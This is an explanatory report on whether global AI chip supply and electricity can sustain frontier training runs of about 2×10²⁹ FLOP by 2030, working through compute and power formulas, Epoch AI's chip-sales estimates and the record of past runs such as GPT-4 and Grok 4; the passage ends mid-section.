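# Can the world's chips and electricity sustain frontier AI training runs to 2030?

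## How chips, power and time set the size of a training run

A training run is the process that turns an untrained AI model into a working one. A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During the run, computers repeatedly feed the model data, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This continues for weeks or months. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, and go on to reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Both stages consist of an enormous number of additions and multiplications of decimal numbers. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a run is its total FLOP.

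*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, July 2026) puts a recent frontier run, one of the largest of its time, at around 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, the run would take about 400 million years. AI companies finish in months by using hundreds of thousands of accelerators, chips built for this arithmetic that are usually measured against Nvidia's H100. The 10²⁶ figure covers only the final run, which produces the released model. Companies use many times that amount of computing on experiments and failed attempts.

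Developers keep enlarging these runs because larger runs have kept producing better models. Performance improves predictably as the total FLOP rises, a pattern that researchers call a scaling law and that has held over many orders of magnitude. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the research group Epoch AI, found little evidence of a plateau. The AI lab Reflection's newer *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that scores also kept rising with more computing during its Beam model's reinforcement learning stage, which ran on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks.

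More efficient algorithms have not shrunk the runs either. EPRI cites an estimate that they cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, yet the largest runs still grew roughly fourfold a year. A company could still decide that the gains from a larger run no longer justify the cost, even if the scaling law holds. xAI's cluster in Memphis cost an estimated $7 billion.

### The arithmetic of a run

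Four quantities fix the size of a run:

**total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds**

FLOP is an amount of arithmetic and FLOP/s is a speed, but much of the literature confusingly uses "FLOPS" for both. Peak FLOP/s is the speed on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, and it is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

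Developers use the same formula in their own accounts. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a fairly small model, reports 235,000 chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, at an average of 65.5 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 21% of peak. Multiplying the chip-hours by 3,600 to get chip-seconds, and then by the speed, gives 5.5×10²² FLOP.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four for an outsider to observe. It is the rate at which the chips do the arithmetic the model strictly needs, roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), as a share of their peak rate. EPRI gives 30–40% as typical of large runs and found no clear trend over time. Meta got 38–43% from up to 16,000 H100s, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Other runs vary more widely. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on only 128 H100s, while Beam's pretraining ran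 at 21% on Nvidia's newer B300. So 40% is a fair working figure, though a little high.

Utilization has limited room to rise. *Deep Ignorance* also quotes a practical maximum for the H100 of about 794 trillion FLOP/s, or 80% of the 989 trillion on the data sheet. A run at 40% utilization could therefore at most double its output, and only with perfect engineering.

### One example in full

An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster of 100,000 has a peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the cluster delivers about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP.

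The electricity follows from a shorter formula:

**power = number of chips × watts per chip, including overhead**

The equipment and cooling that support an AI chip use more power than the chip itself. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. In a 2024 study of whether training could keep growing, Epoch AI multiplied that by 1.96 to include the processors, networking and other equipment around each chip, then by 1.2 for the building's cooling and power distribution, and rounded the result to 1,700 watts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips need 170 megawatts (MW), or 0.17 gigawatts (GW).

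Without the factor of 1.2, the figure is about 140 MW. This is IT power, the draw of the computing equipment alone. The 170 MW is facility power, which the whole site needs from the grid or from its own generators. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, and at large AI sites it runs from about 1.1 to 1.3. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis, for example, counts IT power, so its totals have to be scaled up before they can be compared with a utility's.

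Megawatts and gigawatts measure the rate of energy use, so a run's total energy is its power multiplied by its duration. A run that draws 170 MW for 2,400 hours uses 408,000 megawatt-hours, or about 0.4 terawatt-hours (TWh). For comparison, 1 GW for a whole year is 8.76 TWh. The 0.4 TWh figure is probably too high because it assumes full draw throughout. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers average around 70% of their rated capacity, a share known as the load factor. That would reduce the run's energy to just under 0.3 TWh, though the power connection would still have to cover the peak.

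xAI's Grok 3 training run was close to this example. It used at least 100,000 H100s at the Colossus site in Memphis, perhaps for around 120 days. EPRI puts the site's peak capacity at about 150 MW, or 1,500 watts per chip, so the example overstates power by about 13%. EPRI also estimates that Grok 3 took roughly 4×10²⁶ FLOP to train, almost exactly what the formula gives for 120 days. This match is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because outsiders often estimate such totals from chip counts and durations.

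Changing one assumption at a time separates what costs power from what does not:

| 100,000 H100s | Total FLOP | Facility power | Energy at full draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 100 days | 3.5×10²⁶ | 170 MW | 0.4 TWh |
| Same, at 21% utilisation | 1.8×10²⁶ | 170 MW | 0.4 TWh |
| Same, in 8-bit arithmetic | 6.9×10²⁶ | 170 MW | 0.4 TWh |
| Same, for 200 days | 6.9×10²⁶ | 170 MW | 0.8 TWh |

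Training for longer increases the total computation in a run without requiring more chips or power capacity. Competition limits how long a run can usefully last, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms can eventually overtake a run that lasts too long.

If utilisation and overhead stay constant, the two formulas together imply that the growth in power equals the growth in total FLOP divided by the product of the growth in duration and in FLOP per watt. In EPRI's illustration, training computation grows 4 times a year, duration 1.26 times and chip efficiency 1.4 times, so power grows 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3 times a year. This calculation treats the three rates as independent, but EPRI acknowledges that they are not. A developer short of electricity who gets a more efficient chip may well train a bigger model and draw as much power as before.

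### Number formats and H100-equivalents

A computer stores a decimal number in a fixed number of bits, and fewer bits mean coarser rounding. Most frontier models up to 2025 trained in 16-bit formats. An 8-bit number takes half the memory and half the traffic to move, and the circuits that multiply it are smaller, so a chip can do about twice as many operations in each second. The H100 reaches roughly 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits against 10¹⁵ at 16, with the same 700-watt rating. (NVIDIA's own page lists 3,958 and 1,979 trillion, twice as much. Those figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. For ordinary "dense" arithmetic, halve them.)

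On paper, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of a training run, but EPRI warns that the coarser rounding can make training work less well and that utilisation may drop. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, an early adopter, used a mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic for its V3 model. Epoch AI now treats 8-bit as widely used for training at the major labs in its *AI Chip Sales* database, and researchers have moved on to 4-bit. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares the speed of 4-bit training with the chip's 16-bit peak, which means utilisation can exceed 100%, so readers need to know which peak a utilisation figure is based on to interpret it.

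AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about one and a half of them as one H100.

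Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it measures only peak speed. It leaves out how much memory a chip has, how fast the chip can reach that memory and how well thousands of chips exchange results, all of which affect training. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Those figures concern inference, the running of finished models, so the ratio can't be assumed to hold for training, but they illustrate how much growth in useful work can differ from growth in peak speed.

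The number format used to rate chips can also change estimates of total computing power. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, America's lead over China in AI computing power produced in 2026 would be between 21 and 49 times, depending on whether it rated Nvidia's Blackwell chips at their 4-bit or 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's 2024 study counted H100-equivalents at 16 bits, while its sales database counts them at 8. This difference mostly doesn't affect the count, because halving the bits usually doubles the speed of both the H100 and the chip being compared with it.

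### The benchmark for 2030, and three questions about it

This report uses a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 as its benchmark. Epoch AI reached this figure in a 2024 study by extrapolating growth of about four times a year. Such a run would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and nearly 600 times the worked example. Later sections test the benchmark against the evidence on chips, power and money.

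Whether there is enough compute for a run like that depends on three separate questions, the first of which is whether enough chips exist. Epoch AI estimated that the benchmark run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. When Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, chips sold worldwide already totaled more than 15 million.

Whether one developer can gather enough chips for a single run depends on its share of the world's stock, most of which its rivals hold. The 2024 study assumed that one lab could obtain at most about a fifth of production, so a run on 20 million H100-equivalents would need about 100 million worldwide. A developer must also divide its share between training, experiments and inference, which Epoch AI described in 2025 as accounting for roughly equal parts of AI's power demand. Most developers rent their computing from a hyperscaler, one of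 the few companies with very large fleets of data centres, so the chips they own are a poor guide to the computing they can use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore estimates the computing that developers use separately from what they own.

A training run needs enough power at the site where its chips are installed. A country may generate plenty of electricity and still be unable to deliver a few hundred megawatts to one site by a given date. Colossus alone took 5% of the Memphis utility's peak load. Chips that a company has bought but cannot yet power add nothing to a run, but sales figures still include them. Epoch AI's database, for example, tracks chips delivered, whether or not anyone has switched them on. A power shortage could therefore grow for some time without showing up in chip sales.

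## Counts of chips sold: how much AI computing the world has

Nobody publishes a count of the world's AI accelerators. Nvidia and the other designers report their revenue but only occasionally disclose how many chips they have shipped. Epoch AI has built the most complete public estimate by inferring chip numbers from revenue, so the world total depends heavily on one group's assumptions.

### From revenue to chips

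Nvidia is the simplest case because it reports its revenue from AI computing equipment every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes subtracting 1% to 5% of that revenue for software and cloud services, then splitting the rest among Nvidia's chip models, mainly using what executives have told investors. In one quarter of 2025, for example, executives said Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, made up "nearly 70%" of the total. Epoch AI divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price to get the number of chips, multiplies that number by the model's speed relative to an H100, and adds up the results for all models and quarters.

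For example, a table Epoch AI published in January 2026 lists about $23 billion in sales of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, for the third quarter of 2025. At roughly $43,000 each, that is about 540,000 chips. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so these chips count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents, over a third of all the computing power sold that quarter.

Counting Google's chips takes more steps, because Google designs its TPUs largely for its own data centres and reports no sales of them. It buys them from Broadcom, which handles their physical design and production. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion in revenue from AI chips in fiscal 2024 and told investors that 65–70% of such revenue comes from custom accelerators. After subtracting the roughly $1 billion that Meta spent, Epoch AI attributes $7–7.5 billion to Google. It estimates the price of a TPU by totalling the cost of the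 processor, memory, packaging and other parts, then adding Broadcom's profit margin of about 60%. This gives a price of about $12,000 for the recent TPUv7.

Epoch AI's method varies more for the smaller designers. AMD reports its AI chips together with ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI has to guess the split in most quarters. Its estimate for Amazon relies on the company's February 2026 statement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and its estimate for Huawei combines other analysts' counts.

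### How far off the count could be

Prices are the most obvious weakness in these estimates, because large buyers negotiate their own and rarely disclose them. Epoch AI allows for a B300 price from $38,000 to $49,000, so $23 billion could buy between about 475,000 and 610,000 chips. Most of its 90% intervals for one chip model in one quarter span a factor of about two, though independent errors partly cancel in the total.

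Epoch AI's model infers chip sales from revenue, and a count from Nvidia suggests it is fairly accurate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These errors partly offset each other, but because a Blackwell counts for about 2.5 H100s, the model's total is about 7% too low in computing power.

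Estimates for the other designers have changed much more. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026 it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. It had inferred the higher number from the size of two Amazon data centres, and dropped it once Amazon disclosed its own figure. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% while barely changing their number, because it now thought Google had switched to faster models sooner. A correct count of chips can therefore still give the wrong amount of computing power if the mix of models is wrong. For Huawei's 2025 output, the analyst firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips and the US Commerce Department projected only 200,000, although the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

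These revisions change the world total only slightly. The Trainium2 cut removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, less than 4% of everything sold by the end of 2025. The chip designers that Epoch AI leaves out, including Microsoft, Meta, Intel and several start-ups, would probably add less than 10%. A serious error in the total would have to come from the Nvidia estimate, which has the best evidence behind it.

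Chips sold but not yet running matter more. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, said in May 2025 that its hardware began earning money about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when a chip goes to a server manufacturer, well before any data centre receives it. The faster sales grow, the larger the share of chips that a given delay leaves not yet running. If the stock is growing 2.5 times a year, a delay of one quarter leaves about 20% of the chips ever sold not yet running, and a delay of two quarters leaves 37%. At 1.7 times a year, the same delays leave 12% and 23%.

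Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total, but so far this makes little difference. The chips in its table from 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and scrapping all of them would lower the total at the end of 2025 by only 8%. However, chips stop being used for frontier training before they are retired. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

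### The total so far

Epoch AI launched the database on 8 January 2026 with a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put sales to the end of 2025 at about 20 million. The second figure is higher mostly because the January data ran only to about October 2025.

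It is less certain how many of the 20 million were running. Epoch AI estimates about 16 million if the delay between sale and use is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two quarters.

Chip designers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and Epoch AI found in November that the total grew 2.6-fold over the following year. That implies about 31 million by mid-2026, which is the best available estimate for that year.

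| Date | H100-equivalents sold to date |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 million (Nvidia and Google only) |
| End of 2024 | about 7 million |
| Mid-2025 | about 12 million |
| End of 2025 | about 20 million |
| Mid-2026 | about 31 million (implied by the growth rate) |

By coincidence, the number of physical chips sold by late 2025 was also roughly 20 million. Many were older or smaller models that each count as much less than one H100, while each Blackwell counts as more than one.

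### Whose chips they are

Adding up Epoch AI's January table gives each designer's share of the computing power sold from 2022 to September 2025. The right-hand column replaces the Trainium2 numbers with the lower ones that Epoch AI adopted in March.

| Designer | January 2026 table | With revised Trainium2 count |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 64% | 67% |
| Google | 17% | 18% |
| Amazon | 9% | 6% |
| AMD | 6% | 6% |
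| Huawei | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Nvidia sold only about half of the chips, but its chips were faster than average. The computing power is also concentrated geographically. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page estimates that 72% of the computing power chip designers have sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Google's share may be rising. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Because the mix also shifted towards faster TPUs, the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

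The jump looks smaller over a full year. A single quarter of TPU shipments can reflect the timing of a new model as much as a change in the trend. In the January table, Google's third quarter of 2025 came to about 780,000 TPUs, or 0.8 million H100-equivalents. Over the year, the number of chips hardly rose, while their computing power grew about 2.5 times, roughly as fast as the whole market. Nearly all of that growth came from better chips, so it doesn't imply a similar rise in factory output.

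### Why the growth rates disagree

Epoch AI has published several growth rates, and at first sight they conflict.

| Published | What it measures | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Installed stock, Nvidia only | Since 2019 | 2.3× |
| January 2026 | Quarterly sales, all designers tracked | Since 2022 | 3.3× |
| October 2026 | Quarterly sales, all designers tracked | 2023 only | about 6× |
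| October 2026 | Quarterly sales, all designers tracked | Since 2024 | 2.5× |

The 2.3× figure covers one company, and its period includes the years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when demand for accelerators was far smaller. It also measures the installed stock, whereas the others measure additions. Epoch AI introduced its January 2026 figure of 3.3× as growth in total available computing capacity, but it comes from fitting a trend line to the amount sold each quarter.

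Most of the difference between 3.3× and 2.5× comes from 2023, when companies rushed to buy the new H100. In the January table, Nvidia and Google together sold about 90,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 530,000 a year later, almost six times as many. Any trend line that starts in 2022 includes that surge. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the same table shows growth of about 2.6× a year. The slower rate was already in the January data, so the October figure is not evidence of a new slowdown in 2026.

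The 3.3× figure may also be slightly too high because data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, so their sales enter the series all at once. Epoch AI thinks the effect is likely minimal because the three companies accounted for less than 10% of production at the time, but in its own table they make up about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. The 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 does not account for this gap in coverage.

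It is unclear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, so ordinary quarterly variation could explain them. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026. A few quarters of Rubin sales should help settle the question.

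Growth of 2.5× a year fits the data on spending and prices. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala found that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5. The match is partly luck, since capital expenditure also pays for buildings and power equipment. But it shows that growth in computing depends on both the budgets of a few companies and the rate at which chips improve, which could change separately.

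### Why capacity for agents grew faster

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares two measures of the same stock of chips. Over the year to mid-2026, the stock's peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold.

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the text so far. That record grows large when an agent works on a long task. The chip can often do the arithmetic faster than the data arrives, so faster arithmetic alone would help little. Li's measure therefore accounts for memory and communication between chips, both of which have improved quickly. Nvidia now sells most Blackwells in racks that closely link 72 of them, and the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than its predecessor,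 the B200.

The average for the whole stock understates the improvement because it includes older chips. When a stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, about 60% of it is less than a year old. For total agent capacity to rise 4.6-fold, those newer chips must have provided about 2.25 times as much capacity per unit of peak speed as the older ones.

Training gains less from this. In pretraining, a chip processes a large batch of text at once, so it uses each parameter it fetches for many tokens and spends more of its time on arithmetic. Better memory and links still help, since chips in a training run also wait for data, but the gain would appear as higher utilisation, which has limited room to rise and in which EPRI found no clear trend. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because the model has to generate long attempts at each task before it can learn from them, and that work is inference.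 As developers devote more of their training computation to this stage, training will benefit more.

For projecting the size of training runs, then, the 2.6× is the safer figure, perhaps with a modest allowance for reinforcement learning.

### From today's stock to 2030

If the world's AI computing grows 2.5 times a year, it would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 780 million by the end of 2029 (20 × 2.5⁴). At 1.7 times a year, it would reach about 167 million.

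| End of year | Stock growing 2.5× a year | Stock growing 1.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 50 million | 34 million |
| 2027 | 125 million | 58 million |
| 2028 | 313 million | 98 million |
| 2029 | 780 million | 167 million |

Both columns apply the growth rate to the stock, while the 2.5× that Epoch AI measured in October is the growth of additions. The distinction matters most when growth changes. The stock contains every chip sold so far, so its growth in any year depends on the ratio of that year's additions to the existing stock, which is very high after a boom. The stock was about 7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2025, and designers sold about 13 million more that year. If they sold another 13 million in 2026, with no growth in additions, the stock would still grow by two-thirds.

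If the growth of additions instead fell to 1.7× a year at the start of 2026 and stayed there, the stock would still grow 2.1× in 2026, 1.9× in 2027 and 1.8× in each of the next two years, ending 2029 at about 260 million. Sales figures would show the full slowdown immediately, but four years later the stock would still be growing slightly faster than 1.7× a year. Quarterly additions are therefore a better early sign that the build-out is slowing.

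The figure of 167 million is therefore very cautious. On that path, designers would sell only 14 million H100-equivalents in all of 2026, barely more than in 2025. If the mid-2026 total of 31 million is about right, they sold 11 million in the first half alone. That total is almost exactly on the 2.5× path.

Half a year of agreement is weak evidence about 2029, but there is some evidence for the years between. In Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom says it has secured enough supply to double its AI chip revenue in 2027, to about $115 billion, and to double it again in 2028. If performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the computing power sold would roughly triple each year. But this is a seller's forecast for a business that is winning new customers, it includes networking equipment, and it stops a year before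 the table ends. For additions to grow by only 1.7× a year, growth in chip spending would have to slow from 70% a year to about 14%, or to about 30% if performance per dollar improved at its slower historical rate of 30%. That would be a sharp slowdown, though a conceivable one.

A developer would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents for the benchmark run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP. If it can get a fifth of the world's stock, that stock must total about 100 million. The stock passes 100 million during 2027 on the faster path and at the start of 2029 on the slower one, so by this count enough chips would exist before 2030 on both paths.

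On the slower path, though, a developer would barely have enough chips. Designers would add about 69 million H100-equivalents in 2029, and a developer that bought a fifth of them would get 14 million, too few for the benchmark run. It would have to combine its purchases from 2028 and 2029, about 22 million, and use nearly all of them for the run, leaving almost none for experiments or for serving users. If the last chips were installed three to six months late, the run would not start until 2030. On the faster path, a fifth of the 2029 additions alone would be more than 90 million, and the run would need less than a quarter of those.

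## Records of past training runs: size, length, power and share of a developer's chips

Enough chips may exist before 2030 for a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, about 400 times the size of the largest run with a public estimate. How soon developers could reach that size depends on how fast their runs keep growing and what share of their computing power they will devote to a single run. Past runs are the best evidence on both, though most figures for the leading closed models are outsiders' estimates.

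### How outsiders estimate a run

Epoch AI keeps a large public database of AI models, and its method for estimating a run's training compute depends on what the developer has disclosed. The estimate is easiest when the developer publishes the number of parameters and the amount of training data. For example, Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP.

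Chip counts and durations are the next best evidence. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP in that time. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, which implies utilisation of about 33%, normal for a large run.

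Training cost gives a rougher estimate of a run's size. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and from that Epoch AI could only estimate that the run used between 1.1×10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

When a developer discloses nothing useful about a model, Epoch AI estimates its training computation from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to training computation in models where both are known, then reads off the computation that matches the unknown model's score. It takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the training computation of each known model in turn and estimated it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. The estimate was 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2 and about a third too low for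 the big Llama model.

This method doesn't work for reasoning models, which score higher partly because they do more computation when they answer. Epoch AI gave no specific estimate for several of these, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and said only that their training probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Most leading models since late 2024 are reasoning models, so the record is weakest for recent training runs.

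| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | Leaked chip count and duration |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10²⁵ | Published parameters and data |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4×10²⁵ or 2×10²⁶ | Test scores, or OpenAI's remarks |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4–4.6×10²⁶ | xAI's statements on chips and time |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.5–2×10²⁶ | Comparison with related models |
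| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | Scaled up from Grok 3 |

Epoch AI's researchers have published two figures for GPT-4.5. The lower one is in the database. The higher one is in their white paper with EPRI and is based on OpenAI's description of the model as "a new order of magnitude of compute". In a later newsletter, Epoch AI guessed that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which supports the higher figure.

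### The largest known run

xAI's Grok 4 holds the record at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, used 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity and cost $490 million. It derived the hours from what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up, and it warns that xAI's statements were often vague.

The estimate of 5×10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 looks somewhat high for that number of hours. The worked example of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days uses almost the same number, 240 million H100-hours, and yields 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Grok 4 would have needed 57% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, or 29% in 8-bit, to reach the estimate. The estimated gap between Grok 3 and Grok 4 is also smaller than the likely error in either number, so the two runs may have been about the same size.

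Someone has probably trained a larger model than Grok 4. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, but has acknowledged that it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. The clearest hint of a larger run comes from a personal blog. In April, alby13 (2026) reported that Elon Musk had described a 10-trillion-parameter model that would take about two months to pretrain at xAI's Colossus 2 site. If the run used 300,000 H100-equivalents for those two months, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, it would total about 6×10²⁶ FLOP. But the site was training seven models at once, and nobody has published how its computing power was divided among them.

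A parameter count alone isn't enough to estimate training compute, because most large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those add to the FLOP. In a forum discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, one participant guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has perhaps 10 trillion parameters but uses about 800 billion for each token. With those numbers, Anthropic would have had to use more than 100 trillion tokens for the model's pretraining compute to exceed Grok 4's total training compute.

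### Has the trend held?

Frontier training runs are usually said to grow by a factor of four to five a year. Epoch AI recommended that range after finding similar rates among notable models in general, frontier models, top language models and the top models of leading companies. The exact rate depends on which models are counted. EPRI gives a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018 for the ten largest models of any kind. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives a factor of 5 a year since 2020 for language models alone, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

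A growth rate fitted over six years is weak evidence about growth in the most recent year. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the record for training compute rose 24-fold, or 3.9 times a year. At four times a year, it would reach about 3.6×10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, seven times the size of Grok 4. No public estimate is close to that. Either developers have trained such models without revealing their size, or growth has slowed.

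GPT-5 is the best-documented case of a developer reducing training compute from one model to the next. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. It attributes the drop to reinforcement learning becoming a much cheaper way to improve a model. Until then, developers typically used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for all later training. With the new techniques, a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and still match the old performance. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain now needed $20 million of pretraining, plus the same $2 million of later training as before.

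OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size the old pattern implied for GPT-5, would have used about half of them for three months, while OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and serving users. Josh You didn't expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027.

Both explanations imply that the pause is temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that pace, the computing it uses would grow from a hundredth of pretraining's to an equal amount in eight months. After that, tripling it would take nearly as much additional computing as tripling the whole run. xAI reached this stage early. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the company said it had used ten times as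 much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that developers could keep scaling up reinforcement learning with little effect on total computing for not much more than a year. It also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more computing than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but no public estimate of the computing used to train them confirms or refutes that second prediction.

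The shift also makes FLOP a poorer measure of how much hardware a run uses. During reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating text, which leaves more of their arithmetic capacity idle. A run that divides its chip-time equally between pretraining at 30% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10% performs a third fewer FLOP than a run that only does pretraining, with the same chips and roughly the same power connection. It is also unclear what a run's total should include. If a large model generates the training data for a smaller one, part of the large model's training arguably belongs in the smaller one's total.

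The largest runs haven't always produced the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models were trained with less than three times as much computation as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. A developer can therefore stay competitive for a while without setting records, which makes a longer pause between them more plausible.

### When the trend reaches 2×10²⁹

The benchmark run is 400 times the size of Grok 4. Starting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, steady growth would reach it on these dates:

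| Growth per year | Date of a 2×10²⁹ FLOP run |
|---|---|
| 5× | Spring 2029 |
| 4× | November 2029 |
| 3× | December 2030 |
| 2.5× | January 2032 |

The date depends far more on the growth rate than on the exact size of Grok 4's training run. If that run was half the estimated size, the date would be six months later with growth of four times a year and nine months later with growth of 2.5 times a year.

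A hidden slowdown since 2025 would matter more. If Grok 4 were still the largest run in December 2026 and runs then grew fourfold each year, they would not reach the benchmark until spring 2031. Reaching it by the end of 2030 would require growth of about 4.4 times a year, faster than between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. Each year, runs used 1.69 times as many chips, each chip was 1.41 times as fast, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, additional chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three factors multiply to 3.6 times a year, less than the measured 4.2, mainly because different models lack different data. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had figures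 for it.

Longer runs are the source of growth in training compute most likely to stop contributing, because a rival that starts later can use better methods and chips. If three developers start in January, May and September and all plan to release a model at the end of December, the last to start can use the newest methods and chips but has the least time to train. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms make a given amount of computation worth 3 times as much each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Together, these gains give a developer about 4.05 times as much effective computation per dollar for each year it delays its start.

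The developer that starts in May trains for two-thirds as long as the one that starts in January, but it gets 1.59 times as much from each month of training, so it finishes about 6% ahead. The one that starts in September gets 2.5 times as much from each month as the January starter, but it trains for only a third as long and finishes about 15% behind.

The best length is the point where one more month of training adds exactly as much as one more month of waiting:

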